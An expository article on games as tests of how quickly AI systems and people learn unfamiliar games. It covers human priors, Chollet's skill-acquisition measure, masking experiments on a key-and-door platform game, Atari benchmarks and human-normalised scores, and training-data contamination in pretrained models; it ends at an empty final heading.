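# Games as tests of AI that learns from first exposure, without human cultural knowledge

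## What it means to learn a game from scratch

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence (AI) for as long as the field has existed, because a person and a program can play the same game and their results are easy to compare. Most of these tests have measured skill. A team prepared a program for backgammon, chess or Go, often for years, and then matched it against a strong human player. To test learning, researchers instead give a person and a program a game that neither has played and record how quickly each works it out. The result then depends heavily on each player's prior knowledge, or priors, meaning whatever the player brings to the game, whether inborn, learned in life or absorbed from training data.

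A small browser game shows how much prior knowledge can matter. The screen shows a figure, platforms joined by ladders, spikes, an angry pink creature, a key and a door. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) paid 120 people to finish the game as fast as they could with the arrow keys, and told them nothing about the goal. The players took 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all of them fetched the key before trying the door. They did so because it looked like a key. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of another 120 players reached the key before the door.

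A program with no experience of keys and doors has no reason to prefer the key to a patch of wall. Dubey and colleagues judged this game too large for the learning programs of the day to finish, so they compared people and a program directly on a simpler one, in which a robot climbs past fire and pink enemies to reach a princess. People finished that game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs, while the program needed about 4 million.

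### Agents, rewards and practice

In machine learning, the agent is whatever chooses the moves, whether a person or a program. An observation is what the agent receives from the game at each moment, and an action is something it can do in response. In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that use games for Nintendo's Game Boy, the observations are the frames on the screen and the actions are seven buttons (four directions, A, B and Start). The game also has a state, which includes things the player cannot see, such as what lies in the next room. Each action moves the game from one state to another with some probability, and the agent has to work out the pattern of these changes from the frames alone.

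A reward is a number that measures how well a program is doing, such as the score in an arcade game. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself so that the ones that led to reward become more likely. Early on it acts more or less at random. Throughout, it has to balance repeating what has worked against trying something new, which is hardest when rewards are rare. In the key-and-door game the only reward is a single point at the end, so a program that presses buttons at random may never receive it. For their simpler game, which also gave a reward only at the end, Dubey and colleagues used a program with a built-in form of curiosity, which helps it keep exploring when the game gives no reward. Their human players had less need of such help because they could guess from the picture where the reward was.

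### Two kinds of beginner

"Learning from scratch" has two meanings in this field. It can refer to a blank-slate learner, which starts with untrained weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and learns only from playing. It can also refer to the first exposure to a game of a pretrained model, such as a large language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, images or code.

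A blank-slate learner lacks nearly everything that a human beginner knows. People have been practising on ladders, fire and gravity since infancy, and the figure of 3,000 inputs leaves that practice out. The gap between 3,000 inputs and 4 million therefore does not show that the program's way of learning is a thousand times worse than a person's. But a blank-slate learner can make up for its ignorance with more practice than any person could manage. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, listed this among the weaknesses of older video-game tests, which allowed brute-force methods with billions of simulations. He added that developers usually know the games already and unintentionally build their own insights into their systems.

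That last point means that a system described as a blank slate may still start with some human knowledge. DeepMind described AlphaZero, which reached the top level in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as learning *tabula rasa*. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts the objection of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who considered AlphaZero a hybrid because it did not learn the rules of the games or the method of searching ahead through possible moves, both of which people had supplied. "Blank slate" is therefore best read as a description of the network's weights, and not necessarily of the rest of the system.

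A pretrained model may not be learning a game from scratch, because it may have read a walkthrough in training. In *Pokémon Red*, guards block the gates to Saffron City until the player brings them a drink, and one place to buy the drink is a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A human player has to stumble on this, but Ashok and colleagues report that GPT-5 could state it before playing. When they questioned leading models about the steps needed to get through *Red* and *Crystal*, two official Pokémon games, the models answered almost perfectly. For *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*, two little-documented fan-made games, the models recovered fewer than 30% of the steps.

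The difference also showed in play. On the first frame of *Red*, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash set itself the subgoal of triggering a scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 steps it had its first Pokémon and had reached the next city. In *Brown* the same agent wandered in and out of houses in the starting town and never left. One agent on a handful of games is weak evidence, and *Brown* puts the first Pokémon in the neighbouring town, which could also mislead a person used to the official games. But the agent could not have worked out its first plan in *Red* from the screen alone. The obvious explanation is contamination, the presence of a test's content or close copies of it in the training data.

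Comparing an AI's game results with a person's tends to understate how well the AI learns if it started with no prior knowledge, and to overstate it if the AI was pretrained and the game is famous.

### Chollet's definition

Both distortions come from treating skill as if it were learning. The AI researcher François Chollet set out a way to separate the two in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task says little by itself, because an experimenter can buy as much of it as he likes, either by building knowledge into the system or by letting it train without limit. What should count is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. He defined this over a stated range of tasks. A system earns more credit for reaching a higher level of skill, and for tasks that go further beyond the situations it trained on (their "generalisation difficulty"). It earns less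 the more it knew at the start and the more experience it needed. If one leaves out the weights that he attached to different tasks, his formula has this shape:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet defined each term exactly using algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a given task, priors are the share of the shortest solution's length that the system's starting state already supplies, and experience is the useful information the system picks up along the way. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that length still missing after the system has the best possible solution to its training situations. No general method exists for computing these lengths, so nobody can use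 the formula to score a real player, but it is a practical guide to what a fair test has to control.

Suppose two players finish the key-and-door game in the same number of moves, but only one of them had seen a key before. They showed equal skill, but by Chollet's measure the one who hadn't seen a key did much better, because that player had to learn more of the solution from the game itself. A score doesn't show how much a player learned unless we know what the player knew beforehand, so Chollet's account requires a test to state which priors it assumes and to match them between people and machines.

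*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one sign of it. That weaker claim is enough for a game test, which can measure how efficiently a player learns without settling how much of intelligence that covers.

### Core knowledge and cultural knowledge

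Human players can't forget what a key is, but a test designer can choose games in which knowing about keys does not help, and keep only the priors that all people share. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) proposed candidates for these priors. Drawing on research with infants, adult primates, and children and adults in different cultures, they argued that human knowledge is founded on four systems, which represent objects, agents, number and geometry. The evidence from infants relies on looking time, a method that *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains. An experimenter shows a baby one scene until the baby loses interest, then shows a second scene that differs in one respect, such as a solid object passing into the space of another. If the baby looks longer, it has noticed the difference. Such expectations about objects, simple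 geometry, simple physics and agents with goals are called core knowledge.

Cultural knowledge is what people learn from a society, including its language, symbols and stories, and the habits of its game designers. Spelke notes in her précis of *What Babies Know* that children take in the customs, beliefs and values of the people around them over their first six years, with very little explicit teaching. Players learn the conventions of games in much the same way. Canaan and colleagues give three examples: dragons are typically dangerous, coins are typically worth having, and cracked walls are more likely to give way to a bomb. The last is a genre convention, a habit shared by games of one kind that experienced players expect without being told.

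Core knowledge and game conventions are not always easy to tell apart. A player knows from core knowledge that a platform will hold a figure up, but has to learn the convention that holding down the "up" key makes the figure climb a ladder. A person who has played many games will hardly notice having learned it.

Given this distinction, the phrase "without human knowledge" can mean either that the learner starts blank or that cultural knowledge is of no use in the game. The games in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) fit only the second meaning. Their designers ruled out letters, keys and green for "go", but a model trained on most of the internet is still allowed to play them.

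### Can any test be free of priors?

Canaan and colleagues think that a completely fair contest between a person and a machine is impossible. They list seven ways the two sides can differ: what they perceive, how they act, how much they have practised, what recorded knowledge of the game they can draw on, how much computing power they have, whether they tire or panic, and what common sense they bring. They argue that a machine equal to a person in all seven would in effect have to be a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. The same objection applies to the choice of game, because people invent the games and discard those that other people find baffling, even when the games contain no familiar objects such as keys or coins.

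Two recent tests present their games in different formats, and each format favours some players. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, object that ARC-AGI-3 presents its games as two-dimensional coloured grids and so relies on human habits of seeing. Their own 70 games consist of short strings of text, which they call the natural domain of language models. When they translated five of the grid games into text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. But text games can also favour players with certain prior knowledge. In one of the *DiG-bench* games, Knaves start telling the truth once Knights outnumber them, which is easier to work out for a player who knows the old logic puzzles in which knights tell the truth and knaves lie.

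A test can be informative without being free of priors. Its designers can state the priors and equalise as many as they can by removing symbols that only one side understands, keeping the games secret from developers, and giving both sides the same instructions. I do not expect this to fully answer Canaan and colleagues, but they do not conclude that game tests are worthless.

They observe that each milestone tends to prompt further work on systems that rely less on human expertise and need less practice. Stating a system's priors also lets readers judge how broadly its results apply.

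Four questions make the declaration concrete, and they apply to any game that people propose as a test of learning.

1. *What does a first-time human already know that helps?* The answer depends on which humans. The ARC Prize Foundation tried each of its games on ten members of the public, while Battleday and colleagues recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities, whose members bring a good deal of practice at finding hidden rules.

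2. *What may the machine already have seen?* Developers can check this in part. For *OmniGameArena* (2026), a set of twelve games, they searched the web for the games' names, rules and scoring events, then showed a model screenshots to find out whether it recognised the games or could describe how they worked. Such checks catch what a model can state, which may differ from what it can use. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on adventure games, GPT-4o's answers to 3 of 10 questions showed contamination and invention, yet in one case it failed to carry out the very action it had described.

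3. *What is the player told?* Instructions can change a result completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of Battleday and colleagues' 70 games when it had to discover the rules, and 69 when the researchers supplied them in a short description. The harness, the software that passes the game state to a model, keeps its memory and carries out its moves, can also give things away. Ashok and colleagues point to one for Pokémon that read directly from the game's memory which tiles the player could walk on.

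4. *What is counted?* A test can count games won, minutes, deaths or moves. The ARC Prize Foundation counts moves on first contact and compares them with a human baseline, a measure called action efficiency. Battleday and colleagues chose not to penalise extra moves, because they wanted players to experiment. The choice matters even within a single set of results. On the levels that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and human players beat, the model took 46 steps on average and the people 49, which looks like a tie. Counted by games won, the model managed 18 of 70, and every one of the 70 fell to at least one person on a first attempt.

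## A platform game with its familiar pictures removed

People finish the key-and-door game in under two minutes because they recognise nearly everything in it. Dubey and colleagues wanted to measure how much each part of that recognition helps. Since they couldn't remove players' knowledge, they removed the pictures that draw on it and timed a new group of players on the altered game. This method is called masking, and the drop in performance is an estimate of how much the knowledge had helped.

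The door is at the top of the screen and opens only after the player has collected the key. Touching the pink creature, jumping on the spikes or falling below the lowest platform restarts the game. The design copies the exploration problem of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which learning programs had long performed poorly.

For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players earned $1 for finishing, had at most 30 minutes, and could take part only once, so nobody carried knowledge from one version to another. The researchers recorded each player's time, deaths, and number of different game states reached, a measure of how much of the game the player had to explore. Their counts of keyboard actions come from the simpler robot-and-princess game and are not included in the figures below.

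### What each version took away

The simplest change replaced the objects and ladders with blocks of uniform colour. Players could no longer use semantics, the knowledge of what a picture stands for, and on average they took more than twice as long to finish. They had to touch objects to learn what each one did, and even after getting the key they spent a larger share of their total time reaching the door.

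A second version used misleading pictures. The pink creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Players did worse with these pictures than with plain blocks.

Plain blocks still stand out from the background, and players treat anything that stands out as worth visiting. To remove that cue, the researchers covered every space on the platforms with a coloured block. Most of these blocks did nothing, and the real objects looked the same as they had in the plain-block version. Finding one useful block now gave a player no clue about where to look for the next.

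The next prior concerns affordances, psychologists' term for the actions an object allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. The researchers left the key, the spikes and the creature as they were and filled the empty space with random textures that resembled the platforms and ladders. Players could still see the objects but could not tell where they could walk. This hurt players' performance about as much as removing the objects' meanings had, with no significant difference between the two.

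A player in that version could still learn that one texture holds the figure up and then look for the same texture elsewhere. So the researchers made another version in which every platform and ladder had its own texture, and players could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike. Without affordances, players lost time at the start and then climbed quickly, but without similarity they stayed slow all the way to the top, because nothing they learned on one platform helped with the next.

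Three further versions kept the original pictures and changed how the game responded. In one, the ladders looked normal, but a player had to press "up" and then alternate between left and right to climb them. In another, the researchers rotated the game window 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways. In the last, they reversed the arrow keys.

Finally, the researchers masked semantics, objects, affordances and similarity at once, and left the physics and controls unchanged. Players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25, and many of those who finished said they could do so only by memorising the game.

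| Version | What it removes or breaks | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Sideways gravity | Expectation that things fall downwards | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Reversed arrow keys | Habits of control | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Zigzag ladders | Knowledge of how to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
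| Plain blocks | Semantics | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textured empty space | Affordances | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Swapped pictures | Semantics, with false meanings in their place | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured space, every platform different | Affordances and visual similarity | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere | Semantics and the idea of distinct objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All four visual priors masked | Semantics, objects, affordances, similarity | 20 | 40 | about nine times original |

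The last average probably understates the difficulty, since many people quit before finishing and the clock stopped at 30 minutes for everyone else.

### How firm the ranking is

Dubey and colleagues concluded that knowing particular facts, such as that keys open doors, helps people a good deal, but that general priors about objects and visual consistency help more. They ranked the idea of objects first and visual similarity second, followed by semantics and affordances, and then knowledge of how to use particular objects. They pointed out that infants acquire these priors in roughly the same order. Babies have some notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. On this reading, the priors closest to core knowledge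 matter more than those that culture supplies.

The figures support a weaker version of that conclusion. Of the versions meant to remove one thing, the two that slowed players most each removed two. The decoy version kept the plain blocks, so its players had lost the meanings as well as the objects. The version without similarity kept the textured empty space, so its players had lost the affordances too. It is fairer to compare each version with the one it was built on. Measured that way, hiding the objects added 3.4 minutes and breaking similarity 2.9, while removing semantics added 2.5 and removing affordances 2.9. The order nearly holds, but the gaps are small. Proportionally, the order reverses, since plain blocks made the original game take 2.4 times as long, while the decoys made the plain-block game take only 1.8 times as long.

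A designer could not hide the objects and keep their meanings, because a player has to pick a key out from its surroundings before recognising it. General priors are more basic in the sense that the specific ones depend on them, regardless of the completion times. But removing the meanings alone more than doubled the time players took and more than tripled their deaths, so the experiment does not show that culture contributes little to a first attempt.

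### The same change for a learning program

Besides removing knowledge, masking might also have made the screen harder to look at. To check this, the researchers compared people with a program that had no such knowledge, using the robot-and-princess game. When new textures hid what things were and what they were for, people's time on the game rose from just under a minute to about 2 minutes, and their actions from about 3,000 to 6,500. Forty people played each version. The program needed about 4 million actions with either set of textures.

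These figures are easy to confuse with those of the main experiment. MIT Technology Review reported that masking raised people's times "from a minute to over 20 minutes", but the minute comes from the robot game and the 20 minutes from the key-and-door game. Times rose from one minute to two in the robot game, and from about two minutes to about twenty in the key-and-door game. The magazine also calculated that 4 million actions come to about 37 hours of continuous play.

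Dubey and colleagues then repeated four of their maskings on the small game. The program did as well without semantics, objects or affordances as it had on the original, but without visual similarity it needed nearly twice as many actions. They attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so what it learns about a texture in one place carries over wherever that texture appears. The supposedly blank program therefore started with a prior that its designers had built in.

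The check is useful, but it covers only the small game. Each result is an average of five successful runs, so the results don't show how often the program failed. The check also can't rule out that a busy screen strains human eyes in ways that don't affect a neural network.

### Lost knowledge or false leads

Players may take longer on a masked game because they lack knowledge or because they are misled. Only the plain blocks remove information without adding false information. The swapped pictures mislead players into doing the wrong thing, and players took 1.8 minutes longer with them than with the plain blocks, which directly measures the harm. The decoys add dozens of things to investigate that turn out not to matter. The textured space looks like something to stand on, and the zigzag ladders look like ordinary ladders.

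In a short follow-up, *Human-level but not human-like* (2019), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues hid everything on the screen except the position of the player's figure. People solved this game much faster than a version that showed a full screen but blocked the use of visual priors. Neither group could use what they knew about keys, ladders or platforms, so the lack of that knowledge cannot explain the difference. Some of the twenty minutes must therefore be due to the misleading detail on the screen. The published abstract gives no times, so the size of that part is unclear from it, but the increases in the table are best read as upper limits on how much each prior helps.

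In a game where nothing but the figure moves, a leading learning algorithm of the time finished sooner when it received only the figure's location than when it received the picture. The researchers attributed this to the algorithm's lack of prior knowledge. The figure's location determines nearly everything that matters in such a game, and a picture helps only a player who can interpret it.

Useful prior knowledge can also mislead people when the pictures are clear. In another small game from the 2018 experiment, the researchers placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid extra rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

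### Games where the pictures matter less, or more

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), had already tried a milder mask on another game, *Frostbite*, and found no effect. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could see that something was there but not what it was. The 63 people who played the blurred game averaged 417 points in their first episode, against 356 for the 71 who played the normal one, a difference well within chance. The estimates have a margin of about 200 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as the effect of reading the instruction manual first. People who did that averaged 1,848 points.

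Their explanation is that a beginner can learn little from the pictures in *Frostbite*. A bird might be food or a threat, but the birds actually push the player around, which real birds can't do to a person. The blur also didn't cover the water, ice floes or igloos, so players kept most of what they knew about where to stand. The result is compatible with the one from the platform game, where keys and spikes did what their pictures suggested.

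In the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Brandle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players and found that they sought out objects they could use to make many others. This drive disappeared when people played a version without recognisable meanings. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, likewise found that people bring to video games expectations about what objects are likely to do, beyond any assumptions about how a game's rules are built. When they gave a learning program these expectations, it learned in a more human way.

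How much a player loses when the familiar pictures are removed therefore depends on how closely objects in the game behave as their pictures suggest. The ranking comes from one platform game, and a designer could build another that produces a different ranking.

### Masking for pretrained models

A model trained on human text and images has priors that can be masked, whereas the 2018 program had few. Testing such a model on the original game would now be awkward, because Dubey and colleagues put the code and playable copies of the altered versions online, and a recent model's training data may include descriptions of them. Work from 2026 applies the method to other material.

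*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original design. Its learner plays a small grid game with a key, a door and a goal, and trains on stored clips of its own attempts. A pretrained vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, picks out the clips that show progress. On the largest grid, the learner succeeded in every test episode after a million steps with this help, against 76% with a standard way of choosing clips. The researchers then altered only the frames given to the model. In one version they swapped the pictures, such as drawing keys as lava, and in another they replaced every object with abstract patterns. Both changes slowed the learning, and with the abstract patterns the benefit of the model vanished. The learner's own view of the game never changed, so the loss must come from the model's failure to recognise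 keys and doors. The result shows that the model has visual priors like people's, but it doesn't show how well the model would play without them, because the model only judged the learner's play.

Language models have also faced tasks with the names removed. In *ALBI* (2026), three leading models worked out logical rules from examples, first with meaningful names and then with anonymous ones. All three still solved every task, but needed more rounds of trial and correction: on average, Gemini went from 1.7 to 2.6, Claude from 1.5 to 2.5, and GPT 5.4 Pro from 1.4 to 1.9. These are logic puzzles, not video games, but people given plain blocks showed a similar pattern, mostly succeeding but taking longer.

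Removing familiar names does not hurt performance when the names gave no useful clues. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games whose rules deliberately ignore real-world associations, so that a large enemy may call for a small weapon. When nonsense syllables replaced the ordinary words, the model Qwen3.5-27B did as well as before on one family of tasks and slightly better on the other. As with the birds in *Frostbite*, familiar labels help little when the game's rules do not match them, and may even mislead.

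Measuring how much familiar pictures help a player requires versions of the game with and without them. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models a set of games in which colour was the only clue to an object's identity, and compared their play with existing records of 32 people who had learned the same games in a brain scanner. Several models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. But without a version that has meaningful pictures, the study can't estimate how much such pictures would have helped the models or the people.

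Masking also has a weakness with pretrained models that it did not have with people in 2018. Even when a plain block replaces a key, a model may recognise the whole game from its layout and recall what the block does. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes Pinductor, a system in which a language model works out from recorded play how a small environment behaves. Its rewards fell when vaguer labels replaced the meaningful names of environments and objects. Yet in 48 of 50 runs with the vaguer labels, its output still referred to MiniGrid, the well-known collection of test environments from which such tasks come. These mentions do not prove that the model relied on memory, and its instructions may still have contained other clues.

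## Atari games and the comparison with human players

Researchers who design both a learning program and the game that tests it may unintentionally build a game that suits the program. During the 2010s, many researchers avoided this risk by using existing commercial games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, on a modern computer.

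The program receives the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, up to 60 times a second. It responds with one of 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions with the button pressed or released. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame. A human player sees the same image and score, but also expects that pushing the stick left will move something left.

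Bellemare and colleagues wanted test games that were varied, resembled problems people might face in practice, and came from an independent party, so that the experimenter's preferences could not shape them. Atari's catalogue of more than 500 titles, from shooters and sports to puzzles and adventures, met these conditions better than the small problems that researchers had written for one another. Although the games were neutral between research groups, they gave human players an advantage over programs, because the designers drew ladders, keys and monsters that their customers would recognise.

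Researchers using the software were supposed to tune their programs on a few games and then test them, ideally only once, on games they had not used for tuning. Bellemare and colleagues tuned theirs on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of 123. The split immediately revealed that one of their methods, which tried to identify the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but far worse on the unseen ones.

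### The human-normalised score

A hundred points may be a triumph in one game and nothing in another, so researchers rescale each score using a random player and a person:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A program that plays no better than random button presses gets 0, and one that matches the human player gets 1, or 100%. Subtracting the random score matters because random play earns many points in some games, including more than 10,000 points in *Crazy Climber*.

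The formula became standard after *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested the deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 Atari games. DQN is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The human reference was a professional games tester.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human tester and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's human-normalised score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%.

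Mnih and colleagues called any score of 75% or more human-level, and DQN reached that on 29 of the 49 games. The percentage is DQN's gain over random play divided by the human tester's gain, so it is inflated when the tester barely beats random play. DQN's highest percentage was 2,539% on *Video Pinball*, where the tester scored 17,298 and random play scored 16,257.

### Two hours against 38 days

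The formula does not account for practice. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play. Accounts give this as either 50 million or 200 million frames, and both are correct because DQN chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between.

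*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) estimates that DQN had almost 500 times as much practice as the human tester. It uses *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, to show that this ratio understates the difference in learning speed. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's average. Two improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but one of them was still below 3.5% after its first two hours, when random play scores about 1.5%. Two of the researchers also tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes of practice both had beaten the tester's average of 4,335 points.

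That trial was informal, and its two players had a stake in the result and a video to learn from. Tsividis and colleagues' volunteers had no video or manual, and they averaged less than a tenth of the tester's score in their first episode. The contrast with the program still holds, because the program played for hundreds of hours more than the people did.

A reviewer objected that the human player starts with years of relevant experience and DQN with none. Lake and colleagues agreed that people "never start completely from scratch", and they think this is why people learn so fast. The ratio of 500 to 1 therefore combines the effects of prior knowledge and learning efficiency, as does the gap in Dubey and colleagues' robot game.

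### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game set in a series of rooms. In the first room, the player's character has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope and climb down it, descend a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach a key. The key opens one of two doors to the next rooms. According to *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022), the character loses a life by touching the skull or jumping from too high.

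A person can work out most of this plan by looking at the screen. They know that ladders and ropes are for climbing and that long falls hurt. They also know from their culture that a skull means danger, and from the conventions of the genre that a key is worth fetching when there is a locked door nearby. Dubey and colleagues' masking experiment, on a game with the same kind of problem, showed how much slower people are when such pictures are hidden.

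*Montezuma's Revenge* gives no points until the figure touches the key, so a blank-slate learner has nothing to learn from before then. Salimans and Chen (2018) explain in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that the chance of reaching the key by luck is the product of the chances of completing each part of the sequence, such as getting down the first ladder and then the rope. They estimate that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In their simplest example, a walker on a cliff has two possible actions at each step, one of which is fatal. A random walker needs about 2<sup>N</sup> steps to cross a cliff N steps long, which is roughly a thousand for a 10-step cliff and a million for a 20-step cliff.

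DQN also spent little of its time playing at random. It started with random actions, but after the first million frames it chose nine actions in ten using its own estimates of future reward, which were useless where it had never found a reward. *Frostbite*, by contrast, gives points for each new ice floe, and those points guide a program through the steps of building the igloo.

Later systems got past the first room by adding something to plain trial and error. Salimans and Chen added one recording of a person playing. Their program started just in front of the key, where a single jump earned the reward. Once it succeeded often enough, they moved its starting point slightly earlier in the recording, and repeated this until it could play from the beginning. On the cliff, this method cuts the time needed from exponential in N to about quadratic in N. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program scored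 74,500 after about 50 billion frames, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

The program took its plan from the recording, whereas a human beginner gets one from the pictures, and part of what the program learned was probably specific to that route. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the program's average score fell to 10,000. They noted from casual observation that such disturbances affect human players less.

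*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) added a reward for novelty. One network, with random, fixed weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts poorly on screens unlike those it has trained on, and the program receives the size of the error as a bonus. Earlier forms of artificial curiosity rewarded a program for failing to predict what would happen next, so a television showing static could keep the program watching indefinitely. Random network distillation mostly avoids this problem because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen.

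With this bonus the program often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and it was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. When the researchers withheld the game's score, it still found more than half of the rooms, because picking up keys let it see new places. It learned to do this without being told beforehand that keys might matter. The program needed almost two billion frames, more than a year of continuous play.

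In 2020 a program called Agent57 passed the average human score on all 57 games of the larger Atari set. It needed 78 billion frames per game, or about 41 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that did the same in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. *Montezuma's Revenge* was among the last games on which each program passed the average human score.

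### Atari 100k

Once AI learners could beat the human score on every game with enough practice, researchers began to limit the practice. Atari 100k, in use since about 2020, gives the learner 100,000 actions on each of 26 games. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) explains that the game repeats each action for four frames, so the learner gets 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. The human tester had roughly the same amount of practice.

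*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports the newest result. The researchers trained five copies of the network from BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a strong learner from 2023, and averaged their estimates so that individual errors partly cancelled. The human-normalised score, averaged over the middle half of all runs to keep a few very easy games from dominating, rose from 0.84 to 0.96. A single network of about the same total size scored 0.72. The five copies needed about eight times as much computing as one. To save computing, the researchers reused stored experience less in every version than is best for BBF, so a higher score is probably possible.

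On a typical game in this set, a learner that starts from scratch now comes close to a professional tester after about the same amount of playing time, but results vary widely between games. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes another recent learner, also called NASDAQ, that scored 75 points in *Boxing* and 1,183 in *Alien*. Measured against the human reference scores now in common use, these results are about 620% and 14% respectively.

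| Player | Experience per game | Continuous play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester, 2015 | about 430,000 frames | 2 hours | the 100% mark |
| DQN, 2015 | 200 million frames | 38 days | 75% or more of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
| Novelty bonus, 2018 | 2 billion frames | more than a year | above the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Agent57, 2020 | 78 billion frames | about 41 years | above the human score on all 57 games |
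| Agent57's successor, 2022 | 390 million frames | about 75 days | above the human score on all 57 games |
| Five-network BBF, 2026 | 400,000 frames | just under 2 hours | 0.96 on the middle half of runs over 26 games |

The two-hour limit equalises only playing time. The learner can study its stored experience repeatedly between moves, while the person has prior knowledge. The choice of games also helps the learner. Feigenbaum and colleagues say the 26 games do not need advanced exploration or memory, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is not among them. However, the set does include *Freeway* and *Private Eye*, which Burda and colleagues count as hard to explore. Atari 100k measures the score after a fixed amount of practice, not action efficiency.

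### Pretrained models on Atari

Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a pretrained model may know a great deal about *Breakout* before it first plays. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 20 Atari games. Each prompt described the aim of the game and what each action did. It also included the current frame, clips of the model's last three turns and of the last three that had earned points, and a line of text whenever the model scored or lost a life. The model then chose one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second, and the game paused while the model decided. Each run covered 30 seconds of play.

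Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, had the best average ranks, and random play stayed near the bottom. But for 16 games the researchers could find a program trained on that one game, and it came first in 14 of them. The models often misjudged which way an object was moving. When they saw their whole history instead of selected clips, they tended to get stuck repeating old sequences of actions, whatever the new frames showed.

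These results do not measure how well a model learns an unknown game. Fu and colleagues supplied the rules, and they left out games with sparse feedback or obscure scoring because a player could not pick them up in 30 seconds. The trained programs had also practised their game, while the models played for only half a minute. The test does show that reading about a game, or receiving its rules, is of limited use when the difficulty lies in tracking a projectile that reaches the player in a fifth of a second. Contamination probably distorts results less in such games than in those where the main difficulty is knowing what to do.

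### Famous games, tuned programs, practised people

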